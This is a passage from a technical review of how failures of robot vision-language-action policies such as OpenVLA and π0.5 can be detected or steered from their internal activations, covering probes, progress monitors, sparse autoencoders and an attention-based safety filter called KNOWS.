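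The probe also worked poorly as an alarm. With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of its scores on undisturbed episodes, it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed episode. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails on these tasks even with a clear view. But one step in twenty exceeds such a threshold by definition, and an episode has many steps.

These results support the claim that a detector can extract information related to failure from the activations under the test conditions. They don't show that OpenVLA uses this information to choose actions. Testing that would require changing the relevant activations and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes as predicted. The results also don't show that the activations contain more of this information than the camera images do, because Mahato and Ren did not train a comparable detector on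 the images alone.

### At a new site

A probe is likely to get worse when the robot moves to another kitchen, even if the policy still works well. VLA-TuG's score for timely detection on a real arm fell from 48 to 26 when only the task was new. A new kitchen can also change the lighting, the camera angle and the starting positions, and a fine-tuned policy may represent all of these differently. Gu and colleagues had to train separate detectors for two simulated robots because the two versions of π0 had different activations.

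*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) prepares the detector for such changes by altering the images or the instruction, running the unchanged policy again, and adding the new episodes to both the training and the calibration data. This also produces more failures, which are otherwise scarce. In the calibration episodes for one LIBERO suite, the failure rate rose from 10 to 41 per cent for π0 and from 16 to 80 per cent for OpenVLA. Because the altered scenes include both successes and failures, the detector gains less from treating every altered scene as a failure. The approach covers only changes that developers anticipate and simulate.

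A trial at the site would be more convincing. The engineer could run the probe without acting on its alarms, record its scores for a few dozen successes and failures from new starting positions, and compare it with two simpler detectors, one trained only on the images and one that uses only elapsed time. If the probe does no better than those, reading the activations has no benefit at that site.

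## What has been decoded from the activations of robot policies

A failure score like SAFE's does not show what the activations represent. Other researchers have searched them for specific content, such as the gripper's position, the concept "slow" or the next camera image. A monitor's possible uses for such a finding depend on how much the experiment established.

For the robot that carries a plate past a glass, the glass's position is *decodable* if a simple function can recover it from the policy's activations. The policy *uses* the position if changing those activations would change the arm's path. The activations are *predictive* if one can tell from them that the glass will fall under one action chunk and stay upright under another.

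A monitor can work with a quantity that is decodable from the policy's activations even if the policy doesn't use it. To trust the monitor in a new kitchen, however, an engineer also needs evidence that the policy does use it. Otherwise, the decoded position of a glass may stay correct while the arm swings into the glass. If the policy uses the position, even a wrong reading is informative, because comparing it with a depth camera would show that the policy is acting on a mistake. A filter needs predictions that differ from one action to another.

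### Reading positions with linear probes

A linear probe computes

$$\hat\xi = W^{\top}x + b,$$

where $x$ is a vector of activations and $\hat\xi$ the estimated quantity. Researchers fit $W$ and $b$ to recorded examples and usually report $R^2$ on held-out ones. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect estimates, and 0 means estimates no better than always guessing the average.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, probed OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on recordings from simulated and real robots. They averaged the activations over all token positions and used the best layer for each quantity they predicted. The $R^2$ was 0.81 to 1.00 for gripper position and 0.53 to 0.99 for gripper orientation. Probes for the motion the policy was about to command did clearly worse, and their scores were about a third lower on real recordings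 than in simulation.

Some of these models receive the robot's joint readings, so a probe that finds the gripper's position may just be recovering an input. OpenVLA gets a single image and no joint readings, so it has to work out the position from pixels. In either case, a monitor can already get the gripper's position from the joint encoders, so probes are more useful for quantities that no sensor measures, such as task progress. A probe's uncertainty may also indicate failure. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla found that the confidence of a probe for π0.5's direction of movement was the strongest sign of failure among the signals they compared on LIBERO.

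### Steering

Researchers use activation steering to test whether a policy uses the information a probe decodes. They change the activations while the policy runs. If behaviour shifts in the expected direction, and random changes of similar size have little effect, the policy depends on those activations.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered with vectors already present in the weights. Each feed-forward layer of the network outputs a weighted sum,

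$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i,$$

where the vectors $w_i$ are fixed and the input sets the weights $f_i$. Comparing a $w_i$ with the model's vocabulary gives the words it favours. Häon and colleagues picked 10 or 20 vectors whose words suggested "fast" or "slow" and set their weights to a constant. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved about 28 per cent further on average with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones.

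They also steered π0-FAST on a real arm. The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest movements, while "high" and "fast" changed little. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified commands, which the researchers compared with what the steered versions would have commanded, so the test doesn't show how a robot steered towards "slow" behaves over a whole task. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks. Both problems would also affect a monitor that relied on such a vector.

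Buurmeijer and colleagues steered with their probes instead. If the probe's estimate $\hat\xi$ exceeds a limit $\xi_{\max}$, they add

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\|W\|^2}$$

to the activations. The estimate then changes by $W^{\top}u = \xi_{\max} - \hat\xi$, which brings it exactly to the limit, and no smaller change would do so. This guarantee covers only the probe's output. It would hold even if $W$ were a random vector with no effect on the robot, so only experiments can show whether behaviour follows.

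In their experiments with π0.5, it often did. The table gives the percentage of runs that showed the preferred behaviour, out of 100 simulated runs for the bottle and 50 real runs for each of the others.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Changed prompt | Häon and colleagues' method | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp a full mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
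| Pick a banana, not a fork, for the blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for the oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

This is good evidence that π0.5 uses these activations. It is weaker evidence of safety, since 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6 per cent, and the robot still grasped the mug by the rim in a quarter of runs. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest combining steering with filters that give guarantees about actions. Clipping the commands also worked well when the constraint was a limit on how high the arm lifted an object. Steering is more attractive for preferences such as "not the fork", which are hard to write as a formula.

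The method in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* uses a few successful and failed runs to find a region of activation space associated with success, and steers the policy towards it. The method doesn't require a named quantity, and as with SAFE's score, an operator would not learn what was wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what researchers have thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns its own list of features from unlabelled activations. It approximates each activation vector as

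$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,d_i, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } z_i \text{ different from zero.}$$

There are many more features $d_i$ than dimensions in $x$, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers look at when each feature is active and try to name it, for instance "gripper closing". Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to VLAs in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* and found features they could both interpret and steer.

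Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs, with $k = 64$, and identified 79 concepts. They also tested whether the features preserve the information the policy uses, by replacing π0.5's activations with the SAE's approximation while the robot worked. When they first averaged the activations over the 50 positions in the action chunk, the approximation had an $R^2$ above 0.95, but task success fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Many probes also average over positions, so they may miss the same differences.

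Removing a single feature had no effect on behaviour in 28 to 92 per cent of concept-task combinations, depending on the model, so several features apparently carry the same information. A monitor that watched only one "glass" feature could therefore miss a glass that the network represented through others.

### Instructions and past images

The type of prompt a policy received can be decoded from its activations even when the robot's behaviour does not reflect it. Grant and colleagues gave the policies correct, empty, negated and otherwise altered prompts, and a linear probe identified the type of prompt with over 99 per cent accuracy. But when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 episodes.

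The instruction still matters when the scene doesn't make the task obvious. With an empty prompt, π0.5's success rate fell from 91 to 32 per cent on LIBERO's Object suite and from 93 to 6 per cent on the Goal suite, where the images leave more doubt about what to do. An earlier version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* concluded from about 25,000 episodes that the language pathway was "read but not used". The later version, with about 420,000 episodes, shows that this conclusion was too strong.

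If someone asks for the blue cup and the robot reaches for the green one, a probe could still correctly decode "blue cup" from the instruction. A useful monitor would have to decode which cup the policy is going for and compare that with the request.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied individual words by altering the instructions for 10,000 recorded steps of LIBERO-10 and measuring how π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 responded. For activation patching, they ran the policy on the altered instruction, restored the original activations at one layer, and recorded how much the error in the predicted action changed. They also used a faster gradient-based approximation, whose results had a correlation of 0.95 with the exact method for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5.

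Swapping direction words such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects on GR00T's actions but barely changed the overall pattern of similarities between its activations. A detector of unusual activations might therefore miss a change that sends the arm to the wrong side. Naming an object that was not in the scene had about as little effect on GR00T as using a synonym, so the robot may well carry on with whatever object is there. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so their results show how much the words influence the action but not whether the policy understands them.

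Past images raise a similar question for policies that receive more than the current frame. The previous frame looks much like the present one, so a probe can appear to read memory when it is reading the present. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, corrected for this. They first predicted the previous scene $s_{t-1}$ from the current frame, and then asked a probe to recover only the remainder,

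$$s_{t-1} - \hat s_{t-1 \mid t}.$$

For Octo-Small, a policy that receives two frames, the $R^2$ was 0.389 for the previous scene and at most 0.019 for the remainder. The $R^2$ for the remainder was also close to zero for a larger Octo model and for CronusVLA, which has a different architecture.

To test whether the policies use the past frame, Liao and Cao replaced its activations with those from another episode. On a scale where 1 is the effect of a full swap, doing this at layer 4 of Octo-Small shifted the action by 0.09 when the current image was normal and by 0.14 when it was black. By layer 6, the shift was about 0.04 in both cases. The past frame clearly has some influence in normal conditions, although Liao and Cao describe it as a fallback for when the current frame fails. In CronusVLA, blacking out the current image reduced the past frame's influence.

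These experiments cover only the previous frame, and a policy could store more abstract information about the past. But they give no evidence that a probe could replace a monitor's log of failed attempts.

### Does a policy trained only on actions learn dynamics?

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether OpenVLA has an internal world model even though its training rewards only correct actions. They used 400 LIBERO episodes and turned each image into an embedding $e_t$, the vector that represents the image at the network's input. Probes at four layers then had to predict the change over the next $K$ steps,

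$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t,$$

from the activations at time $t$. The best probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 steps. They did better than probes that received only the current embedding, at every horizon and in all four suites. There was little sign of this in an early version of OpenVLA, so the ability seems to develop with training.

The high scores at 30 steps are less impressive than they look. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at all times, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between its values $K$ steps apart. The change has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The best linear guess from the present value alone explains $\sigma^2(1-\rho)^2$ of it, which gives

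$$R^2 = \frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

As the two moments become unrelated, this rises to 0.5, because a value far above its average will probably come down. This effect accounts for part of the rise with $K$, so the advantage over the current embedding is better evidence than the rise.

Even that advantage doesn't require a model of dynamics. The activations have passed through many layers, so they may describe the present scene more usefully, for instance by indicating which stage of the task the robot has reached. A probe can then learn what usually comes next. The dynamics $f$ cover every possible action, but in Molinari and colleagues' recordings each state comes with only the action that the robot took. A probe can therefore learn at most

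$$F(s) = f(s, \pi(s)),$$

where $\pi$ is whatever controlled the robot. If $\pi$ always steers around the glass, $F$ contains no information about what happens when the arm hits it. The filter for the bag of sweets could predict spills because its world model had learned from random movements and from real spills.

Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into the last two layers of its action expert during another. The robot followed the first task's path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes, although the cameras showed the second scene. The same happened in 52 per cent of episodes with SmolVLA and 57 per cent with GR00T N1.5. On a real arm, they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres after recording, and the gripper went to the old position in all 50 trials.

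They conclude that the activations encode movement to fixed coordinates rather than a representation of the task that could adapt to a new scene. This is convincing for the layers they changed, but those layers are so close to the output that copying the activations at every action position nearly replays the recorded commands. It also overwrites whatever earlier layers computed about the object's new position. Without the copied activations, the policy did go to the moved object. The experiment therefore suggests that a probe on these late layers would reveal where the arm is going, which a monitor can already compute from the action chunk, but little about what the arm will do to the glass.

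OpenVLA's activations help to predict how a scene usually changes, but the experiments so far do not show that it can compare the consequences of different actions. A direct test would feed the network several action chunks for the same scene, including one that hits the glass, and check whether a probe's predictions match the simulated outcomes. π0.5 would be convenient for this test because its action expert already takes an unfinished chunk as input.

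Molinari and colleagues still propose a practical use. A probe would predict the change in the scene, an SAE would translate it into features such as a mug leaving the table, and a person could then veto the action. They did not train the SAE, and because they averaged over image patches, their probes couldn't locate a change within the image. Until someone runs the test with alternative actions, the person would be relying on a prediction of what usually happens, which is least reliable in the unusual situations where a veto matters.

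### Predictors that developers remove after training

Some developers no longer leave prediction to chance. They train the policy to predict the future as well as to act, because this improves its actions, and then remove the predictor before deployment. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, compared four such designs. The simplest is implicit future alignment. During training, a small network reads the policy's activations for the current image, $x^V$, and tries to match an encoding $z$ of the real future frames:

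$$L_{\text{world}} = 1 - \cos\big(\text{MLP}(x^{V}),\, z\big).$$

The policy learns to include information about the future in $x^V$. On LIBERO-Plus, which disturbs the scenes in seven ways, this raised the success rate from 71.8 to 74.1 per cent. The small network is then discarded, so the deployed robot needs no more computation than one trained only on actions. Two of the other designs also discard the component that turns activations into a prediction, and only the design with a separate world predictor keeps it.

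*PreWAM* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy extra input positions called world queries. A predictor reads the activations at these positions and estimates how the image features will change between the current time and several later times. The predictor doesn't run at deployment, but the world queries remain. In policies built on the same framework, a linear probe on these queries estimated how far the gripper would move, with an average error of 17 to 18 millimetres, compared with 55 millimetres for always guessing the average displacement. Chi and colleagues tested the probe on held-out episodes, so the queries clearly contain this information, although it concerns the arm's own motion and not the objects around it.

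An engineer could keep the predictor and give its output to a monitor, but this is a proposal, and the gains in task success are not evidence that it would work. It would require the predictor's weights, which a provider may not release, and enough computing power to run the predictor and encode each new image. The forecast also might not match the chunk the policy samples, because in both designs the predictor reads activations that do not depend on that chunk. If the policy could pass the glass on either side, the forecast might show the arm going left while the chunk sends it right, and the monitor would raise an alarm about a safe movement.

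## Progress probes: monitoring one named quantity

Task progress is a convenient quantity to decode from a policy. No sensor measures it, but its value at each step of a successful recorded run can be calculated from the elapsed time, without hand labeling. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to estimate progress from π0.5's activations. Their monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule.

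### From a reading to an alarm

For a successful demonstration of $T$ steps, the label at step $t$ is the fraction of time remaining,

$$\zeta_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T},$$

which falls from 1 to 0. π0.5 processes each recorded observation, and the researchers average the activations of one layer over all token positions to get a vector $z_t$. They then fit the probe, $\hat\zeta_t = w^{\top}z_t + b$, to the labels. It has about 2,000 parameters and needs no failed runs.

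At run time, the monitor compares the reading with a schedule. If successful demonstrations last $\mu$ steps on average, the score is

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right),$$

and the alarm sounds when $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Suppose the average is 200 steps. At step 120, 40 per cent of the task should remain. If the probe reads 75 per cent, the robot has a lag of 0.35. A robot that is ahead of schedule gets a negative score, which the monitor ignores. Because the schedule comes from demonstrations, a policy that works more slowly than its demonstrators will look late even when it succeeds.

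Rearranging the alarm condition gives

$$t > \mu\,(1 + \delta - \hat\zeta_t),$$

so the monitor is a timeout whose deadline depends on the reading. With $\delta = 0.35$, the deadline is step 270 if the probe reads 0, and step 120 if it reads 0.75. Suppose the robot is on schedule and gets stuck at step 50. The reading stays at 0.75 and the alarm sounds at step 120, which is 150 steps earlier than a fixed timeout at step 270. If the robot gets stuck at step 190, the alarm sounds at step 260 and the probe gains only 10 steps.

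A much lower threshold would cause too many false alarms, because the readings are noisy. On successful simulated runs, the probe had an $R^2$ of 0.83. Labels spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, so the typical error is about $0.29\sqrt{0.17} \approx 0.12$, or 24 steps in a 200-step run.

### Images, activations or actions

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe in the VLABench simulator, on six tasks for which they had fine-tuned π0.5. They fitted it to 300 demonstrations and evaluated it on 600 runs, half of them failures. They compared it with FAIL-Detect, FIPER and STAC, which also learned only from successes, and with SAFE, which learned from 300 failed runs as well.

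Another baseline, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), estimates progress from a video and an instruction, without access to the policy. It is a vision-language model with four billion parameters, trained on over one million recordings, mostly of robots. For successful demonstrations, the progress label is the elapsed fraction $t/T$. Failed attempts have no obvious progress label, so the model also learns to choose the better of two recordings. Both contain eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality. Some training clips run backwards for part of their length, so that the model learns that a robot can lose progress.

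Liang and colleagues reported an average F1 score of 0.81 for detecting failures on a real arm without training on the arm's tasks. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures caught. But 70 of the 100 test runs were failures, so if F1 treats failures as the positive class, as is usual, a monitor that flagged every run would score $2 \times 0.7/1.7 \approx 0.82$. The comparison on VLABench is more informative because it has equal numbers of successes and failures.

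The table gives the AUROC for whole episodes, using the highest score in each run. The column on new tasks gives the average over all 20 ways of splitting the six tasks into three for training each monitor and three for testing it. The fine-tuned Robometer used the same successes and failures as SAFE.

| What it reads | Monitor | Needs failures | All six tasks | New tasks | Milliseconds per check |
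|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | FAIL-Detect on image features | no | 0.881 | 0.667 | 7.3 |
| Images | FIPER, novelty score | no | 0.874 | 0.661 | 0.25 |
| Images | Robometer as supplied | yes | 0.779 | – | 550 |
| Images | Robometer, fine-tuned | yes | 0.922 | – | 550 |
| Activations | FAIL-Detect, logpZO | no | 0.904 | 0.634 | 0.17 |
| Activations | SAFE, MLP | yes | 0.930 | 0.896 | 0.12 |
| Activations | SAFE, LSTM | yes | 0.923 | 0.859 | 0.18 |
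| Activations | progress probe | no | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.026 |
| Actions | FIPER, action-chunk entropy | no | 0.793 | 0.843 | 1.1 |
| Actions | STAC | no | 0.477 | 0.482 | 0.40 |

The probe almost matches SAFE without using any recorded failures, and with 300 runs of each kind, the gap of 0.02 could be due to chance. On familiar tasks, activations have only a small advantage over images. On new tasks, the monitors that measure novelty drop to between 0.63 and 0.67 whether they use images or activations, so access to activations alone does not make a monitor work on new tasks. A new task looks unfamiliar even when it is going well, but a robot halfway through one task may have something in common with a robot halfway through another.

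These tasks were new to the monitors but not to π0.5, which had been fine-tuned on all of them. The probe also needs an expected duration for each new task, and Bhardwaj and colleagues don't explain where that comes from. If estimating it requires demonstrations of the new task, an engineer could also use them to train the probe.

The probe did less well at identifying the moment of failure. The researchers marked when each failed run went wrong, counted every later step as a failure, and calculated the AUROC over individual steps. The probe scored 0.788, compared with 0.894 for SAFE's MLP and 0.857 for FAIL-Detect on image features.

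Its alarms also tend to come late. With false alarms on 5 per cent of successful runs, the probe caught no failures in the first quarter of the episode, 19 per cent by the midpoint, 54 per cent by the three-quarter mark and 64 per cent by the end. SAFE's LSTM caught 37 per cent by the midpoint and 72 per cent by the end. If a robot failed in 50 of 1,000 runs, the probe would catch 32 of the failures, about 10 of them by the midpoint, and raise about 48 false alarms. The usefulness of such late alarms depends on what the robot or operator does next, and *RESCUE* (2026) proposes evaluating monitors together with the interventions they trigger.

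The differences in speed among activation monitors hardly matter, since they all take under a fifth of a millisecond. The times for STAC and FIPER's entropy score evidently leave out the slow step of sampling extra action chunks from the policy. Robometer's delay is a limitation, because a robot running at 50 commands per second carries out about 27 commands during one check. But Robometer works with a hosted policy whose activations are unavailable.

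### Results on a real arm

Bhardwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 for six tasks on a Franka arm, using 60 demonstrations per task, and fitted the probe to the same demonstrations. They tested the probe on 120 runs, ten successes and ten failures per task. The table gives the AUROC over individual steps. "Task left out" means the probe's training excluded that task.

| Task | Probe | Probe, task left out | FAIL-Detect, logpZO | Robometer, fine-tuned | SAFE, MLP |
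|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an open bag of sweets | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Stack a block | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Lift one of two stacked spoons | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Move an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Mean of the entries | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

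When all tasks are in the training data, the paper reports averages of 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for logpZO. Neither matches the mean of the per-task results, and by those means logpZO is slightly ahead. The claim that the probe beats every other monitor on the real arm therefore depends on averages that the paper doesn't explain. For tasks left out of the training data, the published averages do match the per-task results, and the probe clearly leads logpZO, 0.81 to 0.69.

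Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the probe performs poorly on pouring because beans can spill by chance during ordinary movements, and a few spilled beans take up little of the image. That would explain a score near 0.5, but a score of 0.26 means that the lag was usually smaller after a spill. Perhaps the robot spilled more when it poured quickly, which also put it ahead of schedule. This wouldn't explain why the score rises to 0.84 when the probe is trained without the pouring task. With only ten failures, the result may be weak evidence about pouring in general.

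Even the 0.92 for the bag of sweets shows only that the lag tends to be larger after a failure than at other times, not that the probe can predict a spill. A larger lag is useful for calling an operator, but it comes too late to prevent the spill.

### Whether action training matters

π0.5 is built on PaliGemma, a vision-language model. To test whether learning to act makes progress easier to read, Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to PaliGemma and to Robometer.

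| Activations from | $R^2$ for progress | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PaliGemma | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Robometer as supplied | 0.63 | 0.61 |

They conclude that training on actions gives the policy a better representation of progress. The comparison supports an advantage for π0.5, but action training may not be the cause. π0.5 was also fine-tuned on thousands of recordings of these tasks, while PaliGemma was not. π0.5 also receives joint readings, which the paper does not mention giving to PaliGemma. A fairer comparison would use a version of PaliGemma trained on the same recordings without the actions. Since PaliGemma scored 0.88, most of the signal seems to be available without action training.

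### How much of the signal is elapsed time?

The score contains a clock. If the probe were broken and always returned the same number $c$, the score would be

$$s_t = \frac{t}{\mu} + c - 1,$$

which rises steadily and is highest at the last step. The AUROC for whole episodes would then depend only on how long each run lasted, and the broken probe could score close to 1 if failed runs continued to a time limit.

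*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be, using OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, on LIBERO-Spatial. Successful episodes took a median of 13 inferences and failed ones 28, and the number of inferences alone gave an AUROC of 1.000. Four detectors based on disagreement between actions had AUROCs between 0.84 and 1.00 over whole episodes, but only between 0.44 and 0.63 over the first five inferences, which every episode reached. None of these early scores was distinguishable from chance, although only 14 of the 500 episodes failed, so the study could have missed a weak early signal.

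Bhardwaj and colleagues report no result for a simple timeout or for the clock without the probe. They also don't describe comparing runs at equal length, which Gu and colleagues did in *SAFE*. We therefore can't tell how much of the 0.909 comes from the activations. The same doubt applies to the 0.930 for SAFE's MLP in this comparison, because that score is a running total.

The probes on π0.5 and on Robometer used the same schedule but had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.61, which suggests that the quality of the reading matters as well as the clock. The clock alone could still score above 0.61, because a bad reading adds noise that can hide the effect of a good clock.

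Stopping every run at the same step would not fully solve the problem for the scores over individual steps. Suppose half the runs fail, all runs last 100 steps, and every failure occurs at step 60. The failure steps then lie between 60 and 100. A clock ranks a random failure step above a random step from a successful run 80 per cent of the time, and above the earlier steps of failed runs every time. There are 100 steps of the first kind for every 60 of the second, so the clock's AUROC is

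$$\frac{100 \times 0.8 + 60 \times 1}{160} = 0.875.$$

That is higher than the probe's 0.788 in simulation, although the real failures happened at various times and a real clock might do worse.

Li and colleagues propose a better comparison, borrowed from survival analysis. At each step, they include only the episodes still running and test whether the scores so far separate eventual failures from eventual successes. These episodes have all lasted equally long, so elapsed time alone scores 0.5, which is chance. They tried this on a harder version of the suite with an extra mug in the scene, where 51 of 500 episodes failed. A detector that checks consecutive action chunks and another that perturbs the activations were no better than chance for the first seven inferences, but reached 0.70 to 0.79 from about the twelfth. Most successful episodes have finished by then, so the later figures compare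 failures with only the slow successes.

A different monitor that reads activations has been tested directly against a timeout. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features they could name, such as "object grasped" or "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if it still fitted on new episodes. Their monitor, MIND, learns from successes and failures how these features normally behave over time. In simulation, its median alarm came 10 to 28 steps after the start of a failure, depending on the policy and tasks. A timeout that fired once a run had outlasted 95 per cent of successes took 49 to 158 steps.

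So activations can give earlier warnings than a timeout, at least in simulation. But MIND is much more complex than a progress probe. For π0.5 on LIBERO, it used over 4,000 features covering 31 concepts, and it learned from recorded failures. On a real arm, its main version had AUROCs of only 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, with intervals that included chance level. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to operators stopping failed runs about two seconds after they went wrong, which left little of each failure to detect.

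The corresponding test for the progress probe would need no new recordings. An engineer could replace the probe's reading with a constant, recalibrate the threshold to the same false-alarm rate, and compare how soon the two versions detect each failure.

### Stalled tasks and sudden collisions

A progress probe is best suited to detecting a robot that freezes or keeps missing the same handle. Elapsed time increases while decoded progress stays the same, so the lag grows by $1/\mu$ per step. If the robot was on schedule when it got stuck, the alarm comes $\delta\mu$ steps later. In the earlier example that is 70 steps, or 3.5 seconds at 20 steps per second. Some delay is reasonable, since a robot that has paused may recover. Gu and colleagues' annotators also waited a few seconds before marking a frozen robot as failing.

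Stalls are a substantial minority of failures. Podolinsky and colleagues classified π0.5's 110 failures on LIBERO-10, in a test where half the episodes had a partly blocked camera view. The robot got stuck or made no progress in 24.5 per cent of them. Another 17.3 per cent were failed grasps, which may also make progress lag if the robot keeps trying. In 18.2 per cent, it knocked over, pushed away or dropped an object, and in 13.6 per cent it took the right object to the wrong place. With GR00T on a real arm, 12 per cent of failures were stalls and 57 per cent were failed grasps.

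An operator can check a reading of 75 per cent remaining against the video, unlike SAFE's failure score. But the reading doesn't identify the cause of a lag, which may look the same whether the robot has frozen or is searching for a dropped spoon.

The probe can also share the policy's mistakes. Gu and colleagues show episodes in which OpenVLA and π0 missed a grasp but continued as if holding the object. If the activations represent the object as held, the probe may read normal progress until the task ends with the plate still empty. Robometer might detect the mistake because it analyzes the video with a separate model. The probe may also read normal progress if the robot carries the green cup to the sink instead of the blue one, since the robot may still be on schedule. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not break down their results by type of failure, so it isn't known how often the probe detects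 either mistake.

A collision can happen without any lag. Suppose the robot is carrying a plate to the sink at half a metre per second, with a full glass 10 centimetres ahead. It will hit the glass in 0.2 seconds, or four steps at 20 steps per second. Even if the progress reading froze at once, the lag would grow by only $4/200 = 0.02$ before the impact. But the reading should keep rising, because the arm is moving towards the sink as planned. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the score doesn't depend on the distance to the glass.

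## KNOWS: an attention head that tells the barrier function what to avoid

Unlike a progress score, a control barrier function depends on the distance to the glass. But someone has to decide which objects it applies to, and it can't apply to the glass if the robot's task is to pick the glass up. AEGIS chooses one obstacle before the robot moves and leaves everything else on the table unprotected. The objects to avoid also change during a task, since a robot putting a cup on a plate has to get close to the cup first and then to the plate.

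KNOWS, the filter in *Your Model Already Knows*, uses one attention head inside π0.5 to identify the policy's target object, then treats every other movable object as an obstacle. Most of the internal signals in earlier sections raise an alarm at best, while this one changes what a safety filter does. A person can also check this signal against the video.

### Finding the target with one head

π0.5 is a transformer, a network that moves information between positions by attention. Each position computes a query vector $q$ and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ from every position $j$ that it may read:

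$$A_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{i} e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much the position takes from each of the others. Every layer does this several times in parallel with different learned queries and keys, and each of these parallel calculations is a head. The weights from the action positions to the image positions form a coarse map of the parts of the image that feed into the motion.

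π0.5 depends heavily on this connection. When Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, blocked it in every layer, success on four LIBERO suites fell from at least 93.5 per cent to at most 4 per cent. But the peak of π0.5's action-to-image attention fell on a task-relevant region only about 63 per cent of the time, so the overall map is a poor guide to the target. A single head can be better. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs a Few Attention Heads* had already shown that a few heads in ordinary vision-language models locate whatever a text describes.

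KNOWS finds such a head in π0.5 by measuring how much attention each head gives to the object to be grasped and, once the robot has it, to the destination. The measurements came from four episodes, one for each task in SafeLIBERO's Spatial suite, run with a filter that used exact positions from the simulator to prevent collisions. Head 3 in layer 12 scored highest and was used in all the main experiments. The wrist camera gave a weaker signal, probably because the target is often outside its view.

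The KNOWS study did not alter the head to see whether the robot's behaviour changed, so the selection shows that the head's attention correlates with the target, but not that the policy uses the head to choose a target. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) gives a reason for caution, reporting that some positions in π0.5's action expert attract a lot of attention but have little effect on success.

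While the robot works, KNOWS goes through these steps:

1. At the start, a segmentation model outlines every movable object. KNOWS combines the outlines with depth images and fits an ellipsoid around each object. From then on it updates only the ellipsoids' centres. If the arm hides an object, KNOWS keeps its last known position.
2. For each object $i$, it adds up the attention $m_{i,t}$ that falls on the object over the last $K$ frames, and divides by the area $\alpha_{i,t}$ that the object covers in the image:

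$$d_i = \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}}{\sum_t \alpha_{i,t}}.$$

3. The object with the highest density $d_i$ becomes the target if its lead over the next one is at least $\delta$. Otherwise there is no target and every object counts as an obstacle.
4. A quadratic program like the one in AEGIS corrects the command, with one constraint for each obstacle. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the robot stops.

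Dividing attention by area keeps large objects from scoring highest just because of their size. Suppose a plate gets 30 per cent of the attention and covers 3,000 pixels, while a cup gets 20 per cent and covers 1,000. The cup has twice as much attention per pixel, so KNOWS exempts the cup.

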